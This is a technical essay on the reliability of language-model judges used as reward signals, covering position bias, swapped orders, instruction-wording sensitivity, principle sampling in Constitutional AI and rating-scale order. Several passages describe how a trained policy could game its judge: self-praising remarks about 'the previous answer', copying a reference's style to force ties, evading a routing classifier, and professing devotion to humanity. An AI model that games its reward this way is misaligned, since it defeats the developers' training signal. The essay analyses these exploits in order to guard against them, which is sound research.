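
average of the two = d

If position bias adds a constant to the score of whichever answer comes first, averaging over both orders cancels it exactly. Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this for the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the judge picks A to the probability that it picks B. Half the difference between the log-odds in the two orders gives the bias. If A is always shown first, a judge that slightly prefers A looks the same as one that slightly prefers the first position.

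The bonus may not be constant, however. For instance, a confident opening might impress the judge more when it is the first thing the judge reads. Write *b*ᴀ for the bonus when A comes first and *b*ʙ for the bonus when B comes first:

average = ((d + bᴀ) + (d − bʙ)) / 2 = d + (bᴀ − bʙ) / 2

If A gains 0.4 from coming first and B gains only 0.1, averaging the two orders still biases the comparison toward A by 0.15. Swapping the order can't reveal this remaining bias, because the two orders give two measurements and there are three unknowns (the true difference between A and B, and how much each gains from coming first).

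Averaging over both orders cancels the position bonus, even if the bonus is larger for close pairs, as long as it is the same whichever answer comes first. But this requires a graded preference, and most judges return only a verdict. When the difference between the answers, *d*, is smaller than the bonus, the two verdicts contradict each other and average to a tie, so the better answer gets no credit for being better.

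Averaging doesn't remove a preference for long answers, because that preference is part of *d*. A judge that prefers long answers favours the same answer in both orders, so its error keeps the same sign and doesn't cancel. Zhang and colleagues suggest extending their method to length because the length difference changes sign when the answers swap places. This is true if the difference is the first answer's length minus the second's, but it doesn't make the judge's error change sign.

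### One order, two orders or a retrained judge

The remedy that takes the least compute is to pick one of the two orders at random, which needs only one judge call per pair. Each answer then has the same chance of being in the favoured position, but any single verdict is as biased as before.

Swap-and-average has the judge compare the two answers twice, once in each order. Answer A gets 1 if it wins both times, 0 if it loses both times, and 0.5 if the verdicts contradict each other. Swap-and-tie, the rule MT-Bench used, gives the same rewards unless the judge can declare a tie. If A wins in one order and ties in the other, averaging gives it 0.75, whereas the version of swap-and-tie that *LCES* (Shibata and Miyamura, 2025) uses to grade essays gives it 0.5.

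If the judge's software exposes the probability of each verdict, a developer can average those probabilities across both orders instead of averaging the verdicts, which contain less information. Suppose a judge would pick A over B 73% of the time if order had no effect, which corresponds to log-odds of 1, and that its bias towards the later answer shifts the log-odds by 2. When A comes first, its log-odds fall to −1, a probability of 27%. When A comes second, they rise to 3, a probability of 95%. The next table assumes that the judge always returns its more probable verdict.

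| Method | Judge calls | Reward for A |
|---|---|---|
| One random order | 1 | 0 or 1, equally often |
| Both verdicts averaged, or disagreement counted as a tie | 2 | 0.50 |
| Both probabilities averaged | 2 | 0.61 |
| Both log-odds averaged, then turned into a probability | 2 | 0.73 |

Only averaging the log-odds fully recovers the original preference. The gap between the last two rows widens as the bias grows. With a bias as strong as the one fitted to Claude Haiku 4.5, averaging the probabilities would give A only 0.51, while averaging the log-odds would still give 0.73. That result requires a constant bias and probabilities that are accurate even very close to 0 and 1, which are demanding conditions. Zhang and colleagues didn't test it on real probabilities. Their judges returned only verdicts, and they estimated the bias from those verdicts over many swapped pairs.

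Zhu and colleagues object that swap-and-tie takes twice the time and is a compromise that doesn't make the judge more reliable. Instead, they swapped the two answers in each training example, along with GPT-4's scores for them, and added the swapped copies to the training data. The 7-billion-parameter judge then gave consistent verdicts on 78.9% of pairs, up from 73.5%.

The judge's agreement with GPT-4 rose much less than its consistency, from 75.9% to 76.5%. It still contradicted itself on about a fifth of the pairs, so the objection to swap-and-tie is only partly right. Training on swapped pairs reduces contradictions, but a developer still needs a rule for those that remain.

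Another of their experiments shows why a judge's net lean is a poor measure of its position bias. When the judge wrote its explanation before its scores, it favoured the first answer in 15.1% of comparisons and the second in 10.6%. Its net lean towards the first answer was therefore 4.5 percentage points, down from 13.1 when it scored first. But it was inconsistent on nearly as many pairs as before (25.6%, compared with 26.6%), because the drop in errors favouring the first answer was mostly offset by a rise in errors favouring the second.

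*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of handling answer order while training a judge with GRPO. All three judges started from Llama 3.1 8B and trained on 22,000 artificial pairs in which one answer was meant to be worse. The first judge saw each pair in a single random order. The second saw both orders and earned a reward for each correct verdict. The third also saw both orders but earned a reward only if it was right in both. The researchers tested the judges on PPE Correctness, a set of answer pairs for questions with checkable answers.

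| Judge | Accuracy in a single order (mean of both) | Right in both orders | Verdicts that flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.4% | 30.2% | 44.1% |
| One random order | 58.0% | 38.3% | 36.7% |
| Both orders, separate rewards | 58.8% | 39.1% | 36.8% |
| Both orders, reward only if right in both | 58.3% | 43.9% | 28.7% |

Showing both orders had almost no advantage over showing one random order on this test. Rewarding consistency directly did reduce flips, but it didn't change accuracy in a single order. Among pairs where the verdict didn't flip, roughly 62% of verdicts were right with or without the reward.

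On JudgeBench, a harder set of 350 pairs, judges trained on both orders flipped their verdicts less often than judges trained on one random order (27.7% against 32.9%). However, the direction of the position bias differed between judges. The judge trained on both orders with separate rewards was 12 points more accurate in the original order, while the other two trained judges were 11 and 12 points more accurate in the reverse order. A correction tuned for one version of a judge could therefore make the next version worse.

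A pointwise judge scores each answer separately, so it has no position bias. Whitehouse and colleagues trained one on the same pairs, and on PPE Correctness it scored the right answer higher 53.8% of the time and tied 9.4% of the time. The pairwise figure of 43.9% is a stricter measure because it counts a pair only if the judge is right in both orders. If each tie counts as half a success, the pointwise judge gets 58.5%, almost the same as the pairwise judges in a single order. On JudgeBench, it scored about three points higher than the best pairwise judge.

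Switching to pointwise scores can also change which answer wins. Feng and colleagues found that, on the hard version of SAGE, each judge's scores matched its own pairwise verdicts on at most 41.5% of pairs.

### How much accuracy the second order buys

Shibata and Miyamura tested whether correcting for order makes the final grades more accurate. Their judges compared pairs of essays, and a small neural network turned the verdicts into a score for each essay. They compared these scores with human grades using quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. One dataset contained school essays, and the other contained essays by people learning English. Each pair of kappas below gives the result without swap-and-tie first, then the result with it.

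| Judge | School essays: verdicts that change | School essays: kappa | Learners' essays: verdicts that change | Learners' essays: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 42.8% | 0.611 → 0.617 | 51.4% | 0.510 → 0.536 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28.8% | 0.630 → 0.635 | 39.0% | 0.588 → 0.608 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6% | 0.661 → 0.670 | 23.8% | 0.628 → 0.633 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.8% | 0.633 → 0.630 | 10.5% | 0.664 → 0.658 |
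| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 0.649 → 0.653 | 17.0% | 0.648 → 0.645 |

On the learners' essays, the two least consistent judges gained the most, but on the school essays the gains don't follow the inconsistency rate at all. GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse on both datasets. The paper gives no margins of error, so differences of a few thousandths may be due to chance.

Even Mistral-7B gained only 0.026 on a dataset where half its verdicts depended on the order. One likely reason is that the researchers drew ordered pairs at random, so the order was already close to random in the uncorrected version. Each essay's score drew on several comparisons, so much of the position bias would have averaged out. The corrected version also used twice as many judge calls for the same number of pairs. A developer could use the extra calls to judge new pairs instead, and in another of the researchers' experiments, accuracy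 rose with the number of pairs.

A policy's answer may get only one comparison before the training update, so there are no other comparisons to average over within the step. Judging in the second order as well could then matter more than it did for the essays.

### Comparing a policy's answers with a fixed reference

A developer can turn pairwise verdicts into rewards by comparing every answer in a rollout group with the same reference answer and giving 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The policy can't control where the developer puts its answer. A constant bonus for one position affects the whole group alike, as a strict or lenient wording variant does, so the policy can't exploit it. But with a win-or-loss reward, the bonus can still degrade the training signal.

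Suppose that, without position bias, the judge would score four of the policy's answers +0.3, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.3 relative to the reference, but that it adds 0.2 to whichever answer comes first. All but the worst answer beat the reference when the policy's answers come first, and only the best does when they come second. The table shows the resulting GRPO advantages.

| Order | A (+0.3) | B (+0.1) | C (−0.1) | D (−0.3) |
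|---|---|---|---|---|
| No position bias | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Policy's answers always first | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| Policy's answers always second | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Random order shared by the group (average over draws) | +1.15 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −1.15 |
| Both orders, verdicts averaged | +1.41 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −1.41 |

If the policy's answers always come first, the three best answers (A, B and C) all win, so training can't rank them against each other. If the policy's answers always come second, B, C and the worst answer, D, all lose, and those three can't be ranked. Picking one order at random for all four answers at each step reinforces A and discourages D over many steps, without extra judge calls. Judging every answer in both orders gives the same ranking at every step but takes twice as many calls. None of these methods separates B from C, because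 each wins when it comes first and loses when it comes second.

Now suppose the bonus is 0.4. All four answers win when they come first and lose when they come second. If the whole group is judged in the same order, whether fixed or random, all four tie and the policy learns nothing. Averaging the verdicts from both orders doesn't help, because every answer gets 0.5.

As with wording variants, drawing the order separately for each answer is even worse. In seven out of eight groups, GRPO would reinforce whichever answers happened to get the better position.

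If the judge returns a graded preference instead of a verdict, the problem disappears. With the bonus of 0.4, the rewards are 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 when the policy's answers come first, and −0.1, −0.3, −0.5 and −0.7 when they come second. The advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 in both cases, because subtracting the group mean removes the constant bonus. If the bias is constant, a graded reward in one fixed order would therefore be more useful to the policy than verdicts in both orders.

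Some developers may prefer to compare the answers in a group with each other. Each answer can then come first in about half of its comparisons, which spreads a constant position bonus evenly across the answers. However, a group of 16 answers has 120 pairs, so judging every pair in both orders takes 240 judge calls, compared with 32 for judging each answer against a fixed reference in both orders.

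Such comparisons could also run in circles, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. SAGE counts how many of a judge's 30 verdicts per question would have to change to give a coherent ranking. For GPT-5-Chat on the hard version, the average was 6.70. Pairs with contradictory verdicts in the two orders account for at least 6.54 of these, so circles among pairs with consistent verdicts add very little.

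### What an answer could gain from its position

A policy can exploit position if some kinds of answer benefit from their place in the prompt more than others. If its answer always comes second, for example, it might learn to write "unlike the previous answer, this one covers every step". A susceptible judge would reward this remark whether or not it was true. Randomizing the order would put the remark before the answer it refers to half the time, where it makes no sense. But if the remark raises the score by 0.4 in second place and lowers it by 0.1 in first place, it still raises the score by 0.15 on average.

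The first answer might instead influence the standard the judge applies to the second. Feng and colleagues argue that judges change their criteria depending on which answers they see. When a judge wrote one rubric per question and used it for every pair, the inconsistency rate fell by 16.1% in relative terms. One possible exploit of shifting criteria is an answer that opens with a list of what any good answer must contain and then satisfies that list. A fixed rubric would make this harder, but most of the inconsistency remained with the rubric in place.

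Both exploits are hypothetical. Whitehouse and colleagues randomized and swapped the order of answers to train a judge, so their results can't show whether a policy trained against that judge would exploit it less.

Counting contradictory verdicts as a tie lets the policy raise its reward by imitating the reference. An answer that clearly loses to the reference gets 0, while one too close to call often gets 0.5. Imitation is useful if the policy copies the substance, but copying the reference's layout and tone might also be enough to produce contradictory verdicts.

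A stricter option is to apply the minimum rule to the two verdicts, so that an answer gets credit only if it wins in both orders. The remark about the previous answer then earns nothing unless the answer also wins when shown first. If the position bias is constant, the developer can get the same rewards with half as many calls by always showing the policy's answer in the position where the judge is less likely to pick it, because an answer that wins there would also win in the other position. But the order is then fixed again, so the policy can be rewarded for tricks that work only in that position.

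## Instruction wording: how far verdicts move, and sampling instructions in training

A developer who varies the judge's instruction can use only a small sample of the possible wordings. Randomizing the wording would be pointless if it never changed the judge's verdicts. If many verdicts do change, the cause might be errors specific to particular wordings, which randomization can dilute. But the wordings might also differ in meaning, or the judge might give different verdicts even when the prompt stays the same.

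### Five wordings of the same question

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, took judge instructions from published evaluation methods and had Claude 3 Opus write four paraphrases of each. One paraphrase of "Is the response understandable?", for example, replaced "understandable" with "clear and easy to comprehend". Five judge models (GPT-4o, GPT-oss-120B, Llama 3.3 70B, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3-VL-30B) applied these instructions to 12 datasets of dialogues, factual answers and summaries. With 33 combinations of dataset and question, five models and five wordings, there were 825 conditions. A temperature close to zero kept sampling noise low.

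The researchers checked in several ways whether the wordings were equivalent. Human reviewers read each paraphrase to see whether it kept the meaning of the task. Three language models rated the similarity of the wordings at 79% to 84% on average, and a program that compares sentence meanings scored it at 0.93 out of 1, even though the wordings had few words in common. In the most direct check, three annotators rated whether each pair of wordings required the same evaluation task. Their average rating was 76 out of 100, which leaves some room for real differences.

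The prompts contain such differences. The original MT-Bench instruction for rating the general quality of a chatbot's reply tells the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. One paraphrase names coherence and informativeness instead, and another names accuracy and completeness. A judge that follows instructions well should score some replies differently under these wordings. For two of the questions about summaries, one of the five variants also includes a reference summary that the other four leave out. The instructions for checking a factual answer are much closer to true paraphrases.

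To measure how well the five wordings agree, the researchers mainly used Fleiss' kappa. It treats each wording as a separate rater and corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a judge answers "yes" to 90% of questions under each of two wordings, the two sets of verdicts would agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time even if they were independent. An observed agreement of 90% therefore gives a kappa of only (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

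When the judges read an identical prompt five times, kappa was 0.89. Across the five wordings it was much lower, but Subasic and colleagues give two different figures. The text reports a fall to 0.24, while a table by type of question has an average of 0.40:

| What the judge rated | Average kappa across wordings | Range over the five judge models |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the evidence supports an answer | 0.69 | 0.55 to 0.90 |
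| Whether an answer is correct | 0.47 | 0.20 to 0.85 |
| Whether a reply is interesting | 0.39 | 0.15 to 0.55 |
| Whether a reply is specific | 0.39 | 0.23 to 0.55 |
| Whether a reply matches a reference in content | 0.39 | 0.23 to 0.54 |
| Whether a reply is understandable | 0.31 | 0.15 to 0.60 |
| General quality, 1 to 10 (MT-Bench) | 0.28 | 0.20 to 0.42 |
| Quality of a reply, yes or no | 0.26 | 0.16 to 0.41 |

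No weighted average of these rows can be 0.24, because the lowest is 0.26. The table omits the summaries, which might explain part of the gap, but the text also gives a kappa of 0.21 for yes-or-no questions alone, and the table includes all four of those with higher values. The lower figures may also count disagreement between different judge models. The 0.40 figure is safer to use because it comes with separate results for each model.

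A judge's consistency on one question does not reliably predict its consistency on another. Of the five models, GPT-oss-120B had the highest kappa for correctness (0.85) and the lowest for whether a reply is interesting (0.15).

Subasic and colleagues also compared the judges with ten human annotators, who rated 650 items using the same wordings and had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.80. The paper describes the human figures as normalized to a range of 0 to 1 but doesn't give the formula. Kappa can be as low as −1, so if the researchers rescaled it linearly, 0.80 would correspond to an ordinary kappa of 0.60. People would still be more consistent than the judges, but the gap would be about half as large as the paper suggests.

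The similarity of two wordings didn't predict how well their verdicts agreed (a correlation of −0.11), but nearly all the similarity scores fell between 0.92 and 0.95, a range too narrow to reveal much. The researchers also sorted the prompts by features such as the role they assign to the judge, the layout of the criteria and the strictness of the output format, but none of these was reliably associated with higher agreement between judge models.

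### Changed scores and changed rankings

When the answers being compared are all graded with the same randomly drawn wording, a wording that lowers every score by one point would reduce kappa without affecting training. A rewording matters more if it changes how the answers rank.

Subasic and colleagues tested something close to this. Four language models answered the same questions, and one judge model scored their answers under each of the five wordings. For each wording, the researchers ranked the four models by average score. They then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

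| Task | Average tau between wordings | Rank changes | Changes of the top model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General quality, DailyDialog | 1.00 | 0% | 0 of 4 |
| Dialogue quality, Topical-Chat | 0.83 | 10% | 1 of 4 |
| General quality, persona chats | 0.80 | 10% | 2 of 4 |
| Summary quality, SummEval | 0.64 | 40% | 2 of 4 |
| Correctness, SQuAD v2 | 0.18 | 43.3% | 3 of 4 |

On SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, GPT-4o ranked from first to third depending on the wording, and Qwen3.6-Plus ranked anywhere from first to last.

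These results nearly reverse the order of the kappas. General quality had one of the lowest kappas, but the ranking on DailyDialog never changed. Correctness on SQuAD had the most rank changes, although it was one of only two cases with an average kappa above 0.61, a common threshold for acceptable agreement. A likely explanation is that the wordings for general quality make the judge stricter or more lenient towards all four models alike, while on SQuAD the four models are almost equally good. If two models' average scores over 100 questions differ by 0.02 points, raising one of the lower model's answers from 2 to 5 would swap their ranks.

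Answers in a rollout group tend to be close in quality, so they resemble the near-ties on SQuAD more than the clear ranking on DailyDialog. Errors also can't average out within a single group as they could over a hundred questions. Low kappas therefore exaggerate the problem for training when the wordings differ only in harshness, but an unchanged ranking of four models doesn't guarantee stable advantages within a group.

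### Separating wording from the judge's own noise

Any comparison between two wordings also includes the judge's inconsistency when the prompt stays the same. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) separates this inconsistency from the effect of rewording. The judge grades every item four times, twice under each of two wordings. *JudgeSense* then subtracts the agreement between the two wordings from the agreement between identical prompts to find how much rewording reduces agreement.

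They ran 25 judges on 880 items with human labels. On average, rewording cost 18.1 percentage points of agreement when the judge rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. The other tasks offered only two possible verdicts, and there the losses were much smaller. (More than half of the loss on coherence disappears when the researchers merge the five ratings into two.) Here are the average losses and those of five individual judges, in percentage points:

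| Judge | Coherence | Factual accuracy | Better of two answers | More relevant of two passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 33.2 | 11.4 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.6 | 4.4 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.0 | 3.0 | Too few results | 3.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 7.2 | 4.4 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.2 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Average of judges with usable results | 18.1 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.4 |

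Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most consistent of the judges with usable results on all four tasks. A newer or larger model isn't always more stable, though. Llama 4 Scout lost 33.0 points on coherence, about as much as the older and smaller Llama 3 8B. Among three Qwen 3 models, the 32B model lost slightly more on factual accuracy than the 14B model.

Bellibatlu and colleagues treat losses below 2 points as too small to matter in practice. Models from one company probably share weaknesses, so the researchers grouped the judges by company when calculating the margins of error. Only the losses on coherence and factual accuracy then clearly exceeded 2 points. (They chose this threshold after the first results were in.)

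Subasic and colleagues report much worse results, partly because they use a chance-corrected kappa, which falls faster than raw agreement. Their figures for GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.1 measure how well the two models agree with each other, so they do little to support the claim that newer models have the same problem. *JudgeSense* provides better evidence about newer judges, though it includes no OpenAI models.

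The subtraction has a drawback that matters for training. Let *p*ₖ be the probability that the judge gives verdict *k* under one wording, and *q*ₖ the probability under the other. Two calls under the first wording agree with probability Σpₖ², two calls under the second with probability Σqₖ², and one call under each with probability Σpₖqₖ. The measured loss is the average of the first two minus the third:

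loss = (Σpₖ² + Σqₖ²) / 2 − Σpₖqₖ = ½ Σ(pₖ − qₖ)²

When a judge is noisy, a small loss in agreement can hide a large wording-specific error. A judge that accepts an answer every time under one wording and never under another has a loss of 1 on that answer, the maximum. A noisier judge might accept the answer 70% of the time under one wording and 30% under the other. Two of its verdicts then agree 58% of the time when the wording is the same and 42% when it differs, so the loss is only 0.16. But if acceptance earns a reward of 1 and rejection earns 0, rewording changes the expected reward by 0.4. Over many training steps, the noise mostly cancels, but this difference does not.

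Bellibatlu and colleagues called Claude Haiku 4.5 directly and also through an agent program that sent the items in batches of fifty. On coherence, batching reduced the judge's agreement with itself from 99.8% to 68.4%, and its agreement between wordings from 79.2% to 56.0%. The measured effect of rewording, which is the gap between these two rates, fell from 20.6 points to 12.4 even though the judge had become less reliable on both. For this reason the researchers ignore any result where a judge agrees with itself less than 90% of the time.

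They also verified with a program that the two wordings in each pair allow the same answers and don't reverse the question. But no person or independent model rated whether the wordings in each of the 40 pairs call for the same judgment, so some of the measured loss may come from differences in meaning. In an earlier version of the benchmark, since withdrawn, one instruction about factual accuracy reversed the meaning of the possible answers, which inflated disagreement for every judge. In training, a variant like that would reward false statements whenever the developer sampled it.

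Judges can also be sensitive to edits that barely change the wording. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* tested seven judges at temperature zero with three small edits to the instruction: typos in five words, three extra line breaks, or synonyms for five verbs and adjectives. The paper measures how much estimated underlying quality varies among answers with the same rating, and how much that spread changes between versions of the prompt. It expresses the change as a coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, and treats values up to 0.10 as acceptable.

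No judge met this standard on every criterion. For the fluency of summaries, GPT-4o had a value of 0.06 and GPT-4o-mini had 0.60. These values describe how evenly the versions measure quality, so a developer can't use them to work out how many verdicts a typo would change. A version that lowered every rating by one point could still have a perfect value.

More detailed instructions mostly reduced this sensitivity. When GPT-4o rated how natural a dialogue sounded, its sensitivity fell from 0.28 to 0.10 with a more detailed instruction, and to 0.01 when it also had to reason step by step. For GPT-4o-mini, however, adding step-by-step reasoning to the detailed instruction raised sensitivity from 0.21 to 0.47. A developer might reduce wording-specific error by writing one better instruction, without randomly sampling instructions. But the detailed instructions barely improved the judges' ability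 to distinguish good answers from bad, and a single instruction would still give the policy a fixed target.

The same paper argues that rewriting whole sentences creates a new measuring instrument, which developers should test separately. On this view, randomly picking one of five paraphrases is more like rotating among five judges than adding noise to one judge. If one of the five is a bad judge, some of the grades will include its mistakes.

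### What averaging over wordings gains

Three of the datasets that Subasic and colleagues used include human scores. The five wordings disagreed about many individual answers, but on each of these datasets the best wording's correlation with the human scores differed from the original wording's by at most 0.02. Choosing the best wording would therefore gain almost nothing. Combining the wordings could still help, because they are about equally accurate but make partly different errors.

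The researchers compared several ways of combining the five scores. Each figure below is a correlation with the human scores:

| How the scores are combined | Upheld | Topical-Chat | LLM-Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording alone | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Most common score | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Average | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Agreement of more than half, other answers dropped | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
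| Agreement of more than half, other answers averaged | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

Subasic and colleagues recommend the agreement threshold, which has the highest correlation on all three datasets. But this is partly because it drops answers that don't get the same score under more than half of the wordings. The answers that remain are probably the clearly good and clearly bad ones, which are easier for any judge to score. When the researchers averaged the scores of the disputed answers instead of dropping them, the threshold did better than plain averaging on only one dataset, Upheld.

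Dropping answers would also waste many rollouts in training. On tasks with a rating scale, more than half of the wordings agreed on a score in only 58.7% of cases, so in a rollout group of 16, six or seven answers would typically get no reward.

Plain averaging is the more convincing result because it beat the original wording on all three datasets. Taking the most common score did worse than the original wording alone on two of them. That method works well for yes-or-no criteria, but it can evidently lose useful information on a rating scale. For example, with ratings of 3, 3, 4, 5 and 5, the most common score is a tie between 3 and 5, while the average is 4.

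The size of the gain gives a rough idea of how much the wordings overlap. Suppose that each wording's scores have a correlation of *r* with the human scores, that any two wordings have a correlation of *c* with each other, and that all the scores are equally spread out. Averaging *J* wordings then gives a correlation of

r × √(J / (1 + (J − 1)c))

On LLM-Arena, averaging five wordings raised the correlation from about 0.49 to 0.54, which implies that *c* is about 0.78. With that value, an unlimited number of wordings could raise the correlation only to about 0.56. On Upheld, the wordings overlapped less (*c* is about 0.54) and the gain was larger, but the limit is still about 0.58. Under these assumptions, five wordings already provide most of the benefit, and further paraphrases would repeat the remaining error.

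The gain may not require different wordings. Subasic and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare five wordings with five calls to one prompt, which would take the same number of calls. In their baseline, five calls with an identical prompt at a temperature of 0.7 had a kappa of 0.39, about the same as the average across five wordings at a temperature near zero. Repeated calls to one prompt would therefore also produce varied scores to average. Part of the gain may come from the finer scale, because an average of five whole-number ratings can capture smaller differences than a single rating.

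The paper also reports that combining wordings gave more reliable results than combining judge models. But different wordings may lead to the same error, and Subasic and colleagues note that the verdicts may not be independent.

#### Errors that both wordings make

*JudgeSense* makes it possible to estimate how many of a judge's mistakes survive rewording. On a task with two possible verdicts, whenever two wordings disagree, one of them must be wrong. If *e* is the average error rate of the two wordings and *d* is the share of items on which they disagree, then

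share of items that both wordings get wrong = e − d/2

The next table applies this to the most accurate judge on each of the three tasks with two possible verdicts, assuming that the published accuracy is an average over both wordings.

| Task and judge | Wrong verdicts | Verdicts that change | Wrong under both wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.0% | 2.4% | 2.8% |
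| More relevant passage, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10.1% | 4.0% | 8.1% |
| Better answer, Gemma 4 31B | 10.8% | 0.4% | 10.6% |

On these figures, rewording leaves in place 70% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors, 80% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's and 98% of Gemma 4 31B's. Choosing the better of two answers is the closest of these tasks to pairwise judging in training, and on that task random wording would have almost no effect on this judge.

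Some of Gemma's apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements with the human majority, and less consistent judges would have more wording-specific errors. The table also covers only errors on ordinary text, whereas a policy trained for a long time against one wording might find exploits that work only under that wording. Drawing the wording at random would hinder those exploits more than the table suggests. But the policy might equally find exploits that work under every wording.

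#### Asking again only when it matters

To avoid using all five wordings on every answer, Subasic and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict whether the original wording's verdict would match the consensus of all five. The judge reads the other four wordings only when the classifier predicts a mismatch. They estimate that this takes an average of 1.99 calls per answer.

That estimate looks too low for rating scales. It assumes that 69.4% of all verdicts need no further calls, but 69.4% is the share of such verdicts that the classifier correctly recognises. On rating scales, the original wording matched the consensus in only 44% of cases. With that share, and with the classifier missing 14.9% of the verdicts that do need checking, the average is about three calls per answer, or 48 instead of 80 for a rollout group of 16.

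In training, the policy could also exploit the classifier. If the classifier labels an answer safe, the judge grades it under the original wording alone. A policy that learned to write answers that the classifier labels safe would again be graded under a single fixed instruction, with whatever errors are specific to that instruction.

### Drawing principles at random in Constitutional AI

Subasic and colleagues, like Bellibatlu and colleagues, measured judges but did not train a policy. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes a well-known training method that draws the judge's instructions at random, although it varies more than their wording. Researchers at Anthropic trained an assistant to be harmless without human labels for harmful answers. A language model compared the assistant's answers using a short list of written principles, called a constitution.

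*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure in detail. The researchers give the judge a question, two answers and one principle drawn at random from the list. They record the probability the judge assigns to each answer rather than having it write a verdict. They then train a preference model, a type of reward model, on these probabilities and train the policy against the preference model's scores.

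The random draws therefore end before the policy's training begins, so this differs from drawing a new wording at each step. Suppose four principles lead the judge to prefer answer A with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. The judge applies only one principle to each pair, so the target for a given pair could be any of these. But the preference model trains on many similar pairs, and its cross-entropy loss is lowest when its prediction equals the average target, here 0.6. It therefore learns roughly the average over the principles.

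The policy then gets a steady reward without needing several judge calls per answer or a draw shared across a rollout group. But the preference model stays fixed throughout the policy's training, so the policy can exploit any error left in the average, as well as errors the preference model adds by relying on surface features of the answers. Results from this method may not carry over to training that uses the judge's own scores as reward.

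The evidence for drawing principles at random is limited. Kundu and colleagues report that the earlier work on *Constitutional AI* found "more robust" behaviour in the preference model when principles were drawn at random than when a single principle was used to label every pair. This could mean that the preference model, which is the grader, made fewer mistakes, but it doesn't establish that a policy trained against that model exploited it less.

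In the 2023 experiments, the researchers wrote four principles for each of five traits, such as a stated desire for power or for self-preservation, and drew one principle for each comparison. They then replaced these with nine principles about what is good for humanity. They suggest that averaging over all the principles for each label might give better data, but left this for future work because of the extra computation. Applying all nine principles to each of the 97,706 questions would have taken about 880,000 comparisons.

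These principles differ in content as well as wording. Two of the nine are close to paraphrases. Under one, the judge picks the response that is less "existentially risky for the human race", and under the other, the one that is "less risky for humanity in the long run". Under others, the judge considers what the response indicates about the AI's own preferences, or what a person who loves humanity would choose. Suppose a user asks an AI whether it would like more influence over medical research, and it says yes because it could save lives. That answer might look good under a principle about caring for humanity and bad under one about the risk of AI gaining power, and both verdicts could be right.

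Sampling principles at random might therefore improve a preference model simply by covering more requirements, as adding criteria to a rubric would. This benefit is separate from cancelling errors caused by wording, and a developer who sampled paraphrases of a single principle wouldn't get it.

One comparison in the follow-up shows how much the content of the principles matters. Kundu and colleagues trained two preference models on the same questions and answer pairs, changing only the principles the judge used to label them. One model learned from principles about specific traits, the other from the nine about humanity. On some tests the general principles worked nearly as well. But on tests of an AI's stated desire for its own identity, training on the general principles produced a preference for the harmless answer only about 60% of the time. The researchers suggest that this trait is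 less closely connected to what is good for humanity.

They also trained a policy against a preference model based on the general principles. Crowdworkers rated it almost as helpful and harmless as a policy trained with principles aimed at harmful answers, and it expressed less desire for power. The human ratings are valuable because they don't depend on the grader that supplied the reward. However, both policies were trained with lists of several principles, so the comparison doesn't show how much the random draws contributed, let alone the effect of random paraphrases.

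Sampling principles at random would not stop an exploit that satisfies all of them. Under several of the nine principles, the judge assesses what a response indicates or implies about the AI's goals, so an answer could probably do well under most of them by declaring its devotion to humanity, whatever advice it then gave. In the experiments on specific traits, the prompt also always included the same worked examples before the question and labelled the options A and B. Any bias caused by these parts of the prompt would affect the labels under every principle, and the preference model would learn it.

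## Rubric order and rating scale

The order of items in a prompt can affect scores even when the judge grades one answer at a time and there is no second answer to swap. Many prompts describe what each score means, for example from 1 (impossible to follow) to 5 (completely clear). Choosing from such a list is much like answering a multiple-choice question, and a judge may favour an option because of its position. If the prompt covers several criteria, the judge also writes its scores one after another, so each score can influence the next.

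### A score as a multiple-choice answer

If the last option on a rating scale is always 5, a judge that picks it often might favour the last position, or the answers might just be good. To separate these explanations, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) rearranged the options in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* so that each score appeared equally often in each position, a method they call balanced permutation. A scale from 1 to 5 needs ten orders, five that count upwards from different starting points and their mirror images.

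The table lists these orders and the score given under each by a hypothetical judge that rates 3 and 4 as equally suitable and picks whichever comes first.

| Upward order | Judge's choice | Mirror image | Judge's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 2 3 4 5 | 3 | 5 4 3 2 1 | 4 |
| 2 3 4 5 1 | 3 | 1 5 4 3 2 | 4 |
| 3 4 5 1 2 | 3 | 2 1 5 4 3 | 4 |
| 4 5 1 2 3 | 4 | 3 2 1 5 4 | 3 |
| 5 1 2 3 4 | 3 | 4 3 2 1 5 | 4 |

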